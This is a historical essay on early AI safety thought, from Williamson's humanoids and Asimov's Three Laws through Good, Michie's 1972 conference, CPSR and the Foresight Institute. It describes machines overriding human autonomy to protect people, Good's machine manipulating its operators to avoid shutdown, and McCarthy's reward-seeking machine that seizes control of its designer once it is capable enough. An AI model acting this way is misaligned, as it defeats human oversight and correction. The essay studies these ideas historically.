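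Jack Williamson had described a harsher version three years before the Machines, in *With Folded Hands*, which Astounding Science Fiction published in 1947 with a warning that to protect mankind was to destroy it. In the story, robots called humanoids arrive in a town with the motto "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm." They offer their services free and soon replace the police and the bank tellers. They also stop people from doing anything that might hurt them, and operate on the brains of those who remain unhappy about this. Their inventor, Sledge, had designed them after one of his discoveries led to a war that ruined his planet, and he had made sure that no one could misuse them. He tries to destroy them and fails, and after they operate on his brain too, he says that he is happy.

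Stoddard's *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"* reads the story as a comment on Asimov's well-meaning robots rather than a return to the old monsters. Troynovant's *Perfect Servants* notes that the motto requires much the same things as the Three Laws, except self-protection. *AI Risk & Opportunity* treats the story as an early example of "perverse instantiation", Bostrom's term for a machine that satisfies the wording of its goal in a way its makers never intended.

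If anything, Asimov's wording leads to the humanoids' world more directly than Williamson's motto does, because the Three Laws put guarding people above obeying them, while the motto does not rank the two. Suppose a man climbs a ladder to clean his gutters. He might fall, so a robot that stands and watches may be letting him come to harm. If he tells it to leave him alone, the First Law overrides his order. Most of Asimov's robots would let him carry on, but Asimov gave them that restraint without basing it on the laws.

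An obvious repair is to delete the part of the First Law about failing to act. Asimov tried this in another story, in which robots keep rescuing people whose work briefly exposes them to fairly harmless radiation, so officials obtain robots with the shortened law. Such a robot could drop a heavy weight above someone without breaking the law, because it knows it can catch the weight in time. Once the weight is falling, however, the robot has no duty to catch it and could let it hit the person.

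### Why the laws are not a specification

A specification has to define what a machine should do in enough detail for someone to program it. Clarke, an Australian information technology consultant, used Asimov's stories as thought experiments to examine whether any set of laws could reliably control real machines. His two articles appeared in the engineering magazine *IEEE Computer* in December 1993 and January 1994.

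The laws fail partly because "harm" and "human being" can be interpreted in different ways. In one story, a mind-reading robot decides that disappointing people would harm them, so it tells them whatever they want to hear. A designer could define "human being" by skin colour or accent, and a robot could then attack everyone else without breaking any of the laws. Asimov also wrote about two advanced robots that come to count each other as human.

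Even with perfect definitions, almost everything a robot might do carries some risk to someone. In Asimov's first robot story, a robot snatches a girl from the path of a tractor and knocks the breath out of her. Read literally, the First Law forbids both rescuing her and failing to rescue her. Clarke asks how a robot should weigh a likely small injury against an unlikely serious one. Suppose it can carry an injured climber down by one route with a 90 percent chance of a bruise or by another with a 1 percent chance of a broken neck. The bruise is the better risk only if a broken neck is more than 90 times as bad. The First Law does not specify how much worse a broken neck is, so somebody has to supply that figure.

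The laws also produce conflicts that their ranking cannot resolve. A robot may be able to save only one of two people in equal danger, or two people may give it contradictory orders of equal force. Clarke would have the robot recognise the deadlock and choose arbitrarily. This would have freed Speedy, but people could not always predict what the robot would do. People could also exploit the laws deliberately, for example by threatening to kill themselves unless a robot hurts someone else.

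A robot's ignorance can make the First Law useless. In one of the novels, a murderer has one robot add a chemical to a glass of milk and another serve it to the victim. Neither robot knows that it is helping to poison anyone. A character complains that the law should forbid only what a robot knows to be harmful. Such a law is much weaker, because someone can get round it by dividing a crime into tasks that look innocent.

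Clarke tried to write down the extra rules that the stories seemed to assume. His extended set has seven laws. One forbids a robot to act unless the laws govern its actions, and another forbids it to help build a robot that the laws don't govern. He thought even these would not always produce acceptable behaviour. A real set of laws would have to draw on ethics and win political agreement. He expected the result to be a document of "fuzzy generalities" that nobody could program.

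Clarke also worried that people's values might change after they had built the machines. The old values would probably be scattered through the software, with no single part to replace. He thought the Third Law would also make robots resist destruction. This is doubtful, since he had earlier pointed out that the Second Law obliges a robot to let people dismantle it. *The Evitable Conflict* gives a better reason to worry, because the Machines resist under the First Law, which no order can override.

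### A planner that checks for harm

In *The First Law of Robotics* (1994), Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, computer scientists at the University of Washington, tried to turn part of the First Law into a working method. They called their paper "a call to arms" and warned that society would reject autonomous agents unless someone could make them safe. Their examples were much more modest than Asimov's: a construction robot fills a pothole as ordered but leaves a steamroller and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway, and a software agent frees disk space by deleting irreplaceable files.

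Both agents use a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal. Instead of defining harm in general, Weld and Etzioni let people list conditions that the planner must respect. A condition can have one of two strengths:

- **dont-disturb(C)**: if C is true before the plan starts, it must still be true after every action in the plan.
- **restore(C)**: if C is true before the plan starts, it must be true again when the plan ends, unless the goal itself requires it to be false.

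A dont-disturb condition, meant for irreplaceable files, outranks the user's order, as the First Law does. A restore condition gives way to the order and is meant for tasks such as closing drawers and recompressing files after reading them.

Suppose the condition is that every file must either still exist or have a copy on tape. The user asks for more disk space, and the planner considers deleting a paper that has no copy. Before it adds any action to the plan, it compares each effect of the action with each condition. When it finds a conflict, it has four possible responses:

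1. *Disavow* the harm, if the effect was already true at the start. This does not apply here, because the file exists.
2. *Confront* it, if the action does harm only in certain circumstances, by making sure that those circumstances do not arise. This does not apply either, because deletion always removes the file.
3. *Evade* it, by copying the file to tape first.
4. *Refuse* the action and look for another way to free the space.

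The agent will therefore archive the paper or delete something else. If it can do neither, it will disobey the user. Each check is quick because its running time grows only with the number of effects and the length of the condition.

For restore conditions, the planner first finds a safe way to reach the goal, then adds steps to clean up as much as it can. It can therefore choose an action whose mess is impossible to clean up, even when another action would have made no mess. Weld and Etzioni had not met this problem in practice, since most actions in kitchens and on computers are easy to reverse.

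Weld and Etzioni's dont-disturb conditions can never contradict one another, because an agent that does nothing satisfies them all. Doing nothing can break Asimov's First Law, which also requires robots to prevent harm to humans. Weld and Etzioni kept their conditions consistent by leaving out that duty. They considered adding it by applying the conditions to other people's actions as well as the agent's own, but saw several problems. The agent would not know what those people were trying to do, and might tidy up while they were still working. It might also refuse useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers to prevent. They guessed that users would find such an agent extremely annoying. If nobody could turn it off, it might become like Williamson's humanoids.

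The method has two serious limits. First, it assumes that the agent knows everything relevant about the world, that only the agent changes the world, and that every action has a predictable result. Weld and Etzioni acknowledged these assumptions and named them as the most important ones to relax. Second, the planner protects only what somebody has thought to list. If nobody has written a condition about keeping highways clear, the planner leaves the steamroller where it is. Wiener's problem of stating a purpose completely therefore remains, as the problem of listing every condition that matters. Even so, this was technical work on making a machine safe through its own design, twenty years before the earliest such work that *TASRA* cites.

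### "3 Laws Unsafe"

Ten years later, the Singularity Institute used the laws to attract public attention. It launched a website called "3 Laws Unsafe" to coincide with Twentieth Century Fox's release of *I, Robot*, a film that took its title from Asimov's collection. In *Singularity Institute Announces "3 Laws Unsafe" Campaign* (2004), Tyler Emerson, the institute's executive director, promised articles by several authors, weekly polls, a blog and a reading list. He called the constraints in the film "extremely dangerous and excessively lacking as an approach to moral AI", and contrasted them with the institute's own research on a mind that would be "humane in nature", which it had set out in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001). The website Boing Boing carried the announcement on 16 July, the day the film opened.

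The announcement claimed that people often take the laws seriously as a way to guide future AI, and there is some evidence that they do. Readers of a novel by the science fiction writer Robert J. Sawyer kept asking him about the laws, which they thought were guiding AI research. Sawyer (1991) told them in *On Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics* that the laws were not. In November 1999 a member of the Extropians' mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts for transforming humanity through technology, recommended Yudkowsky's arguments against Asimov's laws. Finlayson (1999) replied in *Re: Asimov Laws* that he thought the laws well founded and saw no reason not to build them into machines. Yudkowsky, one of the institute's founders, had therefore made the argument before the institute existed, and the institute repeated it in 2004.

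But readers of the stories had already seen the laws fail, and the film borrowed its central computer's takeover from *The Evitable Conflict*. In its first notice of the campaign, which a blog reposted as *3 Laws Unsafe* (2004), the institute said it hoped to "advance the Asimov tradition of deconstructing the 3 Laws".

pedrochaves, in *History of AI Risk Thought*, goes further and links the laws with the first concerns about AI safety. As a claim about who worried first this is wrong, because Butler and Čapek were earlier. It is more defensible as a claim about remedies. Butler wanted to destroy the machines, whereas Asimov imagined engineers making them safe by design, which is the approach that alignment researchers take. His influence on people who built machines was real too. Joseph Engelberger, who built the first industrial robot, traced his interest in robots to reading *I, Robot*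 as a teenager, and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that after *Runaround* he never stopped thinking about how minds might work. But neither remark concerns safety, and Weld and Etzioni, who did take up the First Law as a research problem, had to replace most of its content.

As a proposal, the laws were mainly a familiar wrong answer that later writers could use to introduce a harder question. The stories about the laws' failure have a better claim to be forerunners of alignment. Muehlhauser's timeline divides the credit similarly. It gives the 1947 entry to Williamson and lists three of Asimov's later works as further reading, including *The Evitable Conflict*, but omits *Runaround*, where the laws first appeared together.

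## Two attempts to organise in the 1970s

In 1970 Good and his friend Donald Michie, who had broken codes together at Bletchley Park during the war, each tried to get other people to work on the dangers of thinking machines. Good called in print for an association. Michie, who ran a department of machine intelligence at the University of Edinburgh, began to plan a conference. Nobody founded the association, and the conference met only once.

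### Good's association

Good (1970) made his proposal in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, published in the first issue of the *International Journal of Environmental Studies*. He sorted computers into thirteen generations, the last five of them still to come, and predicted an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades. Ceruzzi (2022), a historian of computing, recalls that the sequence leads to a machine that spontaneously says "Cogito ergo sum" and soon afterwards "I am that I am", God's words to Moses in Exodus.

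In the warnings quoted in Muehlhauser's timeline, Good conceded that the chance of such a machine arriving soon might be small, but argued that its effects, good or bad, would be so enormous that it was "not too early to entertain the possibility". He hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the implications and the safeguards by 1980. He wrote that this was his main reason for raising the matter, and that "an association for considering it should be started". His argument is much like the one for buying fire insurance, and it holds even if the machine is a long way off, so long as discussing it takes little effort compared with what is at stake.

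Good also explained why standing ready to switch off the machine's power, a safeguard some people had suggested, would fail. He said the machine could recommend its own operators and advise paying them well. It could choose older men who were not worried about losing their jobs, and then replace them with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, later imprisoned or executed. He concluded that people must keep an eye on the machines' "motivation", as they should with politicians.

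At first, people in this story follow the machine's advice because they find it good, so the machine doesn't need force. Wiener had worried that operators would not know when to use the switch. In Good's story, the operators have lost their jobs by the time anyone wants to use it. Good did not explain why the machine would want to stay on, or how anyone could inspect its motivation. Still, he treated the machine's goals as the problem rather than the switch, as alignment researchers now do.

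He was less alarmed by extinction than the story suggests. He thought that if machines that were not conscious replaced people, their society would be pointless and have a value of zero. He preferred that to the many human societies in which most people had lived in misery while a few lived in luxury, because he gave those a negative value.

Readers noticed the paper mainly for a different passage. In his list of early computers, Good had described a British codebreaking machine of 1943 that was still secret. Ceruzzi calls this the first public discussion of the machine, now known as Colossus, but the computer scientist Brian Randell found two earlier, much less detailed references in print, one of them by Michie. Randell was investigating Turing's wartime work for *On Alan Turing and the Origins of Digital Computers*. Michie told him that the machine ran at 5,000 pulses a second, not 100,000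 as Good had written.

The proposal for an association attracted no comparable attention. In 1974 a writer named Julius Lukasiewicz repeated Good's idea that human survival might depend on an ultraintelligent machine, and added that the machine might take over instead. But he doubted that merely intelligent people could predict what it would do. A 2012 article from the Singularity Institute may have been the first to cite the 1970 paper for its discussion of superintelligence. Good had made his proposal in a broad survey of computing, in a new journal about the environment, without a planned meeting, a budget or a list of members. The association never existed, so it did not meet criteria (a) or (b). It would probably have met (c) and (d), since it would have studied safeguards for advanced machines.

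### Michie's conference

Michie found a budget and a meeting place. Powell (2023) reconstructed his efforts in *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents* from the Rockefeller Foundation's archives and Michie's papers. Michie first discussed the idea with the foundation in August 1970. After almost two years of correspondence, it agreed to host the event at Villa Serbelloni, its conference centre at Bellagio on Lake Como.

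Michie had written little on the subject himself, so he supported his request with a paper by Richard Gregory, an experimental psychologist who had helped him found the Edinburgh department. Gregory argued that the social effects of intelligent machines would depend on what kind of intelligence they had, and that important effects often have causes nobody notices. Horse-drawn buses, for example, had led builders to put poor housing in valleys that were hard to drain, and the people who lived there fell ill. He also held that whether to use a machine as a judge was a moral question, which nobody could settle by adding up the machine's results. To avoid the worst effects, he proposed designing machines so that their intelligence differed substantially from human intelligence.

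In April 1971 Michie still planned to call the meeting *The Social Responsibility of the Machine Intelligence Worker*. He described its subject as possible threats to man, including unemployment, military dangers and damage to people's view of their own intellect. By the time the group met, the title was *The Social Implications of Machine Intelligence Research*, and its terms of reference covered good applications as well as bad ones. Powell regards the change as significant. The new title dropped the reference to what researchers ought to do, and implications can be forecast without anyone having to act.

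Ten men took part, from 11 to 15 June 1972. Nine worked in computing, at universities or at companies such as IBM, Xerox and Mitsubishi Electric. One, Robert Taylor, had spent five years at the Pentagon's research agency. The tenth was Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a director of the Bank of Scotland. Michie invited him as a "lay assessor" because Balfour took a personal interest in machine intelligence. Michie insisted that his own wife, the psychologist Jean Hayes Michie, was a genuine member of the conference. William Olson, the villa's director, conceded but still grouped her with the other participants' wives. Olson thought the group badly needed "social anthropologists, political scientists, and philosophers".

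The reading was almost as narrow. It included Good's 1965 paper on the ultraintelligent machine, two technical papers that did not mention social effects, and a critical article by Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT. Powell points out that Michie left out Wiener's 1960 article. Michie also seems to have chosen the wrong paper by Good, since Good had called in his 1970 paper for something close to what Michie was trying to arrange.

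### McCarthy's letter

The most detailed statement of a participant's views is a letter that John McCarthy sent to Michie on 21 April 1972, seven weeks before the meeting. In eleven numbered points, he set out the position he would take at Serbelloni. McCarthy had organised the 1956 workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name. Powell places him at MIT, but he wrote on the letterhead of Stanford University's computer science department.

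McCarthy began by agreeing with Good on nearly everything. He thought it was probably possible to write programs more intelligent than people in every way. He said this might take five years or five hundred, because it needed fundamental discoveries and perhaps a stroke of genius like Newton's or Einstein's. He thought robots were unlikely ever to be people's equal partners, since a machine that matched a person would far surpass them as soon as it ran on the next generation of computer.

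In his fourth and fifth points, McCarthy explained why this did not frighten him. He argued that robots would not develop a human desire for freedom or power unless somebody deliberately programmed it into them. He thought it would be easier and better to have machines advise people on how to reach their goals within stated constraints. AI would help people understand the consequences of their choices better than before, and they could devise adequate safeguards for acting on its advice, though he did not describe any. McCarthy was responding to the fear of a machine with human ambitions and did not address Wiener's concern about a machine that has no ambitions but does harm because people stated its purpose badly.

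In his sixth point, he said the biggest unknown was what would happen to human motivation once people had complete knowledge of the universe and power limited only by physical law. He wondered whether they would want to occupy the whole galaxy.

McCarthy then distinguished two ways of building AI. One was to work out what intelligence is and program computers accordingly, which he favoured and thought more likely to succeed. The other was to build a system that improves itself in ways its makers do not understand, which he thought might be dangerous without precautions. He imagined a machine programmed to get its designer to press a reward button. Controlling the designer might be easier for the machine than satisfying him.

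Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose the machine has 100 turns and can earn one press of the button in each. If it works honestly, it earns 60 presses. If it instead learns to control the designer, it earns none while it is learning and one every turn after that. A clumsy machine that needs 50 turns to gain control would earn only 50 presses, so it works honestly, while a more capable machine that needs 20 turns would earn 80, so it takes control. Although both machines have the same goal, an engineer who tested only the clumsy one would see good behaviour and learn nothing about what the other would do.

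McCarthy added that existing efforts of this kind were too primitive to be dangerous. He was right about the machines of 1972, but in the example, the fact that a machine is harmless while weak is no evidence of how it will behave later. He had noticed that a reward can be obtained without providing the service it is meant to encourage. Researchers could have studied this problem theoretically at the time.

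McCarthy's ninth point was that policy on AI of human level or above could wait. Once people understood such a machine well enough to build it, they would know much more about the consequences of different policies, and they could also ask the machine. Relying on its answer has the same flaw as Good's plan of 1965, because the answer is only useful if the machine is already trustworthy. McCarthy also rejected the suggestion that scientists should refuse AI's help, as climbers would refuse a helicopter to the summit. He wrote that too many urgent problems needed solving, and that if science had to become a game, it should do so later.

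In the last two points he predicted that near-term AI would matter less to society than computer terminals in people's homes, and doubted that the conference would be much use, saying the participants might just waste one another's time.

That doubt may explain a mistake in later accounts. The philosopher Margaret Boden wrote in 2016 that McCarthy had refused to join the meeting. Powell corrects her, because a Rockefeller Foundation document on the conference lists McCarthy as an expert speaker. But Powell also repeats from Boden's book the remark that it was "too early to speculate", and McCarthy wrote nothing of the kind in the letter. He speculated about galaxies in it, and he thought it was too early for policy.

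### Five days at Villa Serbelloni

Michie gave the participants the same questionnaire on the first and last days. He asked when machines would match adult human intelligence, whether human culture would flourish or atrophy as a result, and whether there was a significant risk of an eventual "take-over".

Cordell Green of Stanford wrote an outline of the topics. According to Powell, the risks in it included:

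- people losing their freedom as machines take over decisions
- people losing control of systems too complex to understand
- automatic networks that run cities without regard for human values
- help for "political megalomaniacs"
- new ways for elected governments to watch, persuade and coerce their citizens
- cut-throat international competition in machine intelligence.

The outline also mentioned people merging with intelligent computers to form "mixed societies", and classed this as controversial rather than a risk. The expected benefits included a richer mental life for ordinary citizens, aids for artists and composers, and an overwhelming contribution to science.

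In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, Michie (1973) described how people might lose control. Cities would link the computers that ran their traffic, sewage, banking, police and hospitals. Research on robots for space and the oceans would later, as a by-product, give these networks the ability to plan and make decisions. City dwellers could come to depend on systems that nobody fully understood. This scenario doesn't require a superintelligent or hostile machine. It applies Wiener's fear that understanding would arrive too late to the case of public services.

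Unlike Wiener, the group had an answer to this. It suggested auditing computer programs, teaching people how to use intelligent systems, and researching "program-understanding programs" that would explain what other programs were doing. It also suggested that the state should control access to large databases to guard against the megalomaniacs. The research on program-understanding programs was a real technical proposal for keeping machines under control, but it also meant more of the work that the participants already did. Powell notes that they largely preferred technical remedies to political ones.

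In a conclusion they all signed at the end, they acknowledged that computing and automation were already having important social consequences, but held that more time was needed before machine intelligence was "developed to any significant degree". The conclusion committed nobody to further work, so the Serbelloni conference fails criterion (a). It also fails (b), because it had no members or money of its own after June 1972. It meets (c), and comes close to (d) only in its plans for programs that understand other programs.

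### A poll of 67 computer scientists

A larger group shared some of the ten men's worries. In his 1973 article in *Nature*, Michie reported a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. One question concerned the risk of an ultimate "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered called the risk negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming".

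According to *Michie Survey*, a summary by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, the respondents split into three groups of roughly similar size, which expected a machine to match people after 20 years, after 50, or later still. Most also thought that success would enhance human culture. Some of them probably expected both this benefit and a serious chance of losing control.

These results are hard to interpret. Michie gave no counts for the takeover question and did not report how many people skipped it. More than 30 people thought the risk at least substantial if all 67 answered, but only about ten did if 20 answered. The reported answers also jump from negligible to substantial, so someone who thought the risk small but real had no obvious choice. AI Impacts says that Michie hardly described the method and that it is unclear whether he ran the poll. Powell, who worked from the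 archives, attributes the poll to him and identifies the questionnaire as the one from Villa Serbelloni.

On any of these readings, the poll suggests that several working computer scientists in 1972 believed machines might well take over. An organisation needs such people as recruits, but the poll had no question about whether any of them would give up time to do something about it.

### The Lighthill report and Michie's later attempts

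By then Michie was also fighting for his department. Its main support had come from the Science Research Council, which funded British university science. In September 1971 the council's chairman, Brian Flowers, asked the mathematician James Lighthill to assess artificial intelligence, according to the Centre for Scientific Archives' catalogue of Lighthill's papers. Lighthill was a distinguished expert on fluids and an outsider to AI. The inquiry was apparently independent, but Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, shows that the council gave it initial direction.

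Lighthill dated his survey July 1972. The council published it early the next year with comments by other scientists, and the volume became known as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). He divided the field into three parts. Category A was advanced automation for practical purposes, and category C was the use of computers to study the brain. He found respectable if disappointing results in both. Category B, which he identified with building robots, was supposed to bridge the two. He found so little progress there that he doubted whether AI was a coherent field. He blamed much of the disappointment on the "combinatorial explosion", in which the number of possibilities a program must consider multiplies as its problem grows.

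McCarthy replied that the classification left out the aim of most AI researchers, which was to study intelligence for its own sake. Michie wrote a long defence of his department, but the council was not persuaded. *Brain boxes*, a history by the Royal Society's archivist (Bushell, 2025), describes how funding for basic AI research in Britain quickly dried up. The department was also breaking up. Gregory had left in 1970, and Christopher Longuet-Higgins, its third founder, sided with Lighthill in print and moved to Sussex in 1974.

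Through all this, Michie kept trying to continue the work of the Serbelloni conference. He had told readers of *Nature* that the conference was an early stage of a study "expected to occupy a number of years". In 1973 he asked for £4,000 to spend two years on it, consulting the same group and some outside experts on education and politics, subjects he admitted the group had treated superficially. Balfour had warned him that there seemed "rather little support" for this among the others.

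The request for £4,000 was modest. Agar found that Lighthill charged £12.60 a day for 39 days' work on his survey, a total of £491.40. At that rate, £4,000 would have paid for about 317 days of one person's time.

Michie next tried to reconvene the group on the Greek island of Spetsai, but failed in 1974, 1975 and 1976 for lack of money and participants. As his colleagues lost interest, he invited the Oxford historian Michael Hurst and the Labour politician Shirley Williams. He raised the subject at a workshop in Leningrad in 1977 and at some point proposed an undergraduate course at Edinburgh. In 1983 he founded a new institution, the Turing Institute in Glasgow, but it was a laboratory for building AI.

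Even the two-year study would not have been an alignment organisation. It would have had funding and a small staff, but it would have been temporary and dealt mainly with society's response to the machines. It matters because regular meetings and a paid study, which Good's proposal lacked, could have brought together the half of Michie's respondents who were worried.

### Whether it was too early

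Powell argues that the participants were disingenuous when they said 1972 was too early. They had just spent five days forecasting the future and listing its dangers. She attributes the delay to their faith in their own research and the threat to their funding.

The dates fit the first explanation fairly well. In April 1971, before anyone had approached Lighthill, Michie's plan mentioned only threats. The benefits appear in documents written after the inquiry had begun. Lighthill's report also shows why talk of superintelligence had become risky for researchers. He complained that in 1972 "able and respected scientists" were still writing to him with predictions of machine intelligence beyond the human level by 2000, and he contrasted such forecasts with the field's record. Anyone who warned the public about these machines had to claim they were coming, and Lighthill was using that claim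 as evidence against AI.

But funding explains less than Powell suggests. She writes that Michie knew before the conference that the report would take money away from his work. In February 1972, however, he was still demanding that Lighthill "be for us" or "get with it", which suggests he hoped to change the result. Agar dates the notes Michie made when he first read the report to August, two months after Serbelloni. Michie had the most to lose of all the participants, and he was also the one who kept trying. McCarthy did not depend on the British council, although Powell notes that government money for basic research was shrinking in America too. Balfour, a banker with no research to protect, also doubted that the time was right. Lack of money probably did more damage after 1973, when it helped to sink the later meetings.

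Faith in research explains McCarthy's position much better. His whole case for postponing policy was that AI would make the choices clearer, and Green's outline contained similar hopes. Powell treats this as speculation by people who claimed speculation was premature. The charge does not really fit McCarthy's letter, since he set out his speculations openly and gave reasons for them. He was overconfident, but there is little sign that he was insincere.

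He also had a reasonable case for waiting. The best robots of the time could assemble a car's water pump from two pieces, a gasket and six screws, or stack rings on pegs. Michie remarked that a computer had guided Apollo to the Moon and back, but a trip to the tobacconist and back was a much harder problem because the stairs might be blocked or the front door locked. Detailed rules for superintelligent machines would have been guesswork. Some technical work might also have been wasted, since researchers later largely abandoned the methods of the 1970s for neural networks.

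This is a good argument against regulating such machines in 1972, but a poor one against studying them, which is all that Good and Michie had proposed. McCarthy thought that human-level AI might be only five years away. If it had been, and if adequate safeguards took ten years to work out, anyone who waited for the machine before starting would have had no adequate safeguards for a decade. He also expected the machine to surpass people with the next generation of computer, which would leave very little time to learn from it first. At least one problem could already be studied, because McCarthy had described it in his eighth point.

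## Organisations before 2000 that came close

Michie could not find the money or the colleagues for a second meeting. Over the next two decades several American groups found both, and one grew to more than 3,000 members. These groups lasted for years and had their own people, so they easily pass criteria (a) and (b) of the four-part test for an alignment organisation. Whether each passes (c) and (d) depends on what it did about advanced AI.

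### Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility

In October 1981, researchers at Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto, California, began to discuss the growing threat of nuclear war on an internal mailing list. People from Stanford and nearby companies joined them, and the group became Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR). CPSR held its organisational meeting in June 1982 and incorporated in March 1983, according to *Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility*, its entry in the archival catalogue SNAC. In their history of CPSR's first decade, *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism*, Finn and DuPont (2020) describe how the founders copied the methods and local chapters of Physicians for Social Responsibility, a doctors' group that opposed nuclear war.

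CPSR soon had two government programmes to criticise. In March 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", an automatic defence against Soviet missiles. That year the Pentagon's research agency also launched the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion over ten years on AI and the computers to run it. Its first planned applications were a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for pilots, and a battle-management system for an aircraft carrier group.

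CPSR criticised Star Wars mainly on engineering grounds. It argued that the software would be too large and complex to trust, that nobody could test it under real conditions, and that the enemy might attack in a way the programmers had not expected. Jacky's *Against artificial intelligence in weapons* collects his articles from those years, including one that explained the software problem in *The Atlantic* in June 1985.

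Three of CPSR's leaders, Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman, wrote directly about AI in a 1984 article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. They warned that AI systems, like all computer systems, "may act inappropriately in unanticipated situations". They considered this a fundamental limit on reliability and argued against letting such systems make decisions that could have devastating consequences.

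Wiener had feared that a capable machine in charge of nuclear weapons would pursue the wrong purpose, whereas CPSR expected a machine to fail because it could not cope with new situations. Greater intelligence would make the machine Wiener feared more dangerous, but it might reduce the failures CPSR expected. CPSR's remedy was to keep AI away from such decisions. This was sensible, but it fails criterion (d) because it does not change the AI itself.

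Criterion (c) is harder to judge. The founding statement that Finn and DuPont quote is about computers in general and their part in the threat of nuclear war. The notice of CPSR's closure, Public Sphere Project's *CPSR Dissolution and Gary Chapman, Winner of CPSR's Norbert Wiener Award*, traces its launch in 1981 to opposition to the military use of AI under the Strategic Computing Initiative. That account would put AI close to CPSR's founding purpose, but the initiative did not exist until 1983.

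The group also drifted away from weapons. At its peak in 1988–89 it had 21 chapters and 3,100 paying members. Then the Cold War ended, many founders became less active, and foundations stopped giving. In 1990 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a new group that defended civil liberties online, helped to rescue CPSR with $275,000, the largest gift in its history, on condition that CPSR spend it on that cause. By 1995 membership had fallen to 1,800, and the members were working on privacy, workplaces and community networks. CPSR closed in 2013. The closing notice announced its last Norbert Wiener Award and quoted a passage from Wiener's 1960 article about scientists' duty to look ahead, not the one about putting the right purpose into a machine.

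CPSR still matters to the history of alignment because it showed that hundreds of computer scientists would organise against a danger in their own field, so unwillingness to do so cannot explain Michie's failure. Finn and DuPont report that a major computing conference refused the group a booth, and that some members lost opportunities because the military funded so much research.

### Engineers who made software safe

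CPSR thought some software could never be safe enough for its task, whereas system safety engineers worked on machines that people were going to use anyway. System safety grew out of American missile programmes in the 1950s and had its own society by the 1960s. Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist, extended its methods to software in the 1980s and set them out in *Safeware* (1995).

Leveson's best-known investigation, with Clark Turner, was of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. The machine could treat patients with electrons or with X-rays, which needed a far stronger beam with a metal target in its path. In one accident, an operator selected X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry within eight seconds. Part of the program did not register the correction, and the strong beam reached the patient without the target in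 its path. An older model had the same programming error, but separate hardware shut off the beam before it could hurt anyone. The manufacturer had left that hardware out of the Therac-25 because it trusted the software.

A system safety engineer starts from the harm and works backwards:

1. List the hazards, such as a strong beam with no target.
2. For each hazard, find the combinations of faults, mistakes and events that could produce it.
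3. Change the design so that those combinations cannot happen.
4. If that is impossible, add a barrier, such as a device that cuts off the beam, and a way to limit the damage.

Leveson insisted that safety differs from reliability. A program is reliable if it does what its specification requires, but a reliable program can still kill someone if the specification left something out. This is close to Wiener's point about purposes, but the engineers also had a routine for finding omissions before anyone started the machine, which Wiener lacked.

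The routine works because an ordinary machine does not look for ways round its barriers. Once engineers have fitted the Therac-25 with a device that cuts off the beam, they need to worry only about the device breaking or someone disabling it. Engineers can list the accidents that would defeat a barrier, but a machine cleverer than they are might find a way round it that they had not thought of. In Good's 1970 story, for example, the machine has its operators replaced long before anyone tries to switch it off.

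System safety therefore fails criterion (c) and meets (d) only for machines without goals of their own. It is still more closely related to alignment than its small place in the usual histories suggests. Its central question is how a machine that works as specified can do harm, a question Asimov's readers knew mainly from fiction.

### The Foresight Institute and *Engines of Creation*

The strongest candidate is the Foresight Institute, but it prepared for a technology other than AI. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler (1986) imagined "assemblers", microscopic machines that would build almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. Minsky wrote the foreword. In the same year, Drexler and Christine Peterson founded the institute in California to promote this technology, which they called nanotechnology, and to prepare for its dangers.

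Drexler's argument relied on AI because he expected machines built from assemblers to be too complicated for people to design. He wanted "engines of design", AI systems that would automate engineering, and left open whether machines could be conscious. In a chapter on destructive uses, he also warned that both thinking machines and assemblers threatened people and life on Earth, because machines were improving much faster than people.

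Eric Drexler did not think bans would work, because commercial and military competition would push the research abroad or underground. The Foresight Institute's history lists his alternatives, including sealed laboratories for dangerous experiments, assemblers that can make only approved products, and open development by a large consortium, so that nobody suspects a secret weapon. He also proposed "fact forums", in which impartial juries would settle technical disputes before governments made policy.

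The book also discusses how to build trustworthy systems from parts that sometimes fail. Drexler's main answer was redundancy, or using more parts than the job requires. For software, this means having separate teams write different programs for the same task and comparing the programs' answers. Suppose three programs are each wrong once in 1,000 cases and the system uses the majority answer. If their errors are independent, at least two are wrong together only about three times in a million.

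The vote's reliability depends heavily on that independence. If half of each program's errors come from hard cases that all three teams get wrong, the vote fails at least once in 2,000 cases, hardly better than a single program. In 1986, the year the book came out, John Knight and Leveson published a test of the assumption. They had 27 programs written separately to the same specification, ran each on a million cases, and found that the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

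Redundancy helps even less when the purpose is badly chosen. If the owner of Wiener's bottle factory forgets to specify when production should stop, three programs that follow the specification perfectly will all keep production running. Drexler had a partial method for making machines meet their specifications, but specifying the right purpose remained an open problem.

The institute itself spent most of its effort on nanotechnology. It held its first research conference in Palo Alto in October 1989, awarded prizes, and offered $250,000 to whoever first built both a working robot arm and a computing device at molecular scale. By its own account, its main concern was always building things with atomic precision and the consequences of doing so. AI was also a regular topic. Foresight Institute's 2009 blog post *Nanotech and AI* says that people at its meetings had argued since the first conference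 about whether nanotechnology or AI would arrive first.

From June 2000 to April 2006, Foresight helped write guidelines for developing nanotechnology responsibly. An alignment organisation might have done similar work for AI. Foresight eventually turned to AI as well, and *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, 2018) discussed the risks of artificial general intelligence alongside those of nanotechnology and insecure computers. By then, AI alignment was a well-established field.

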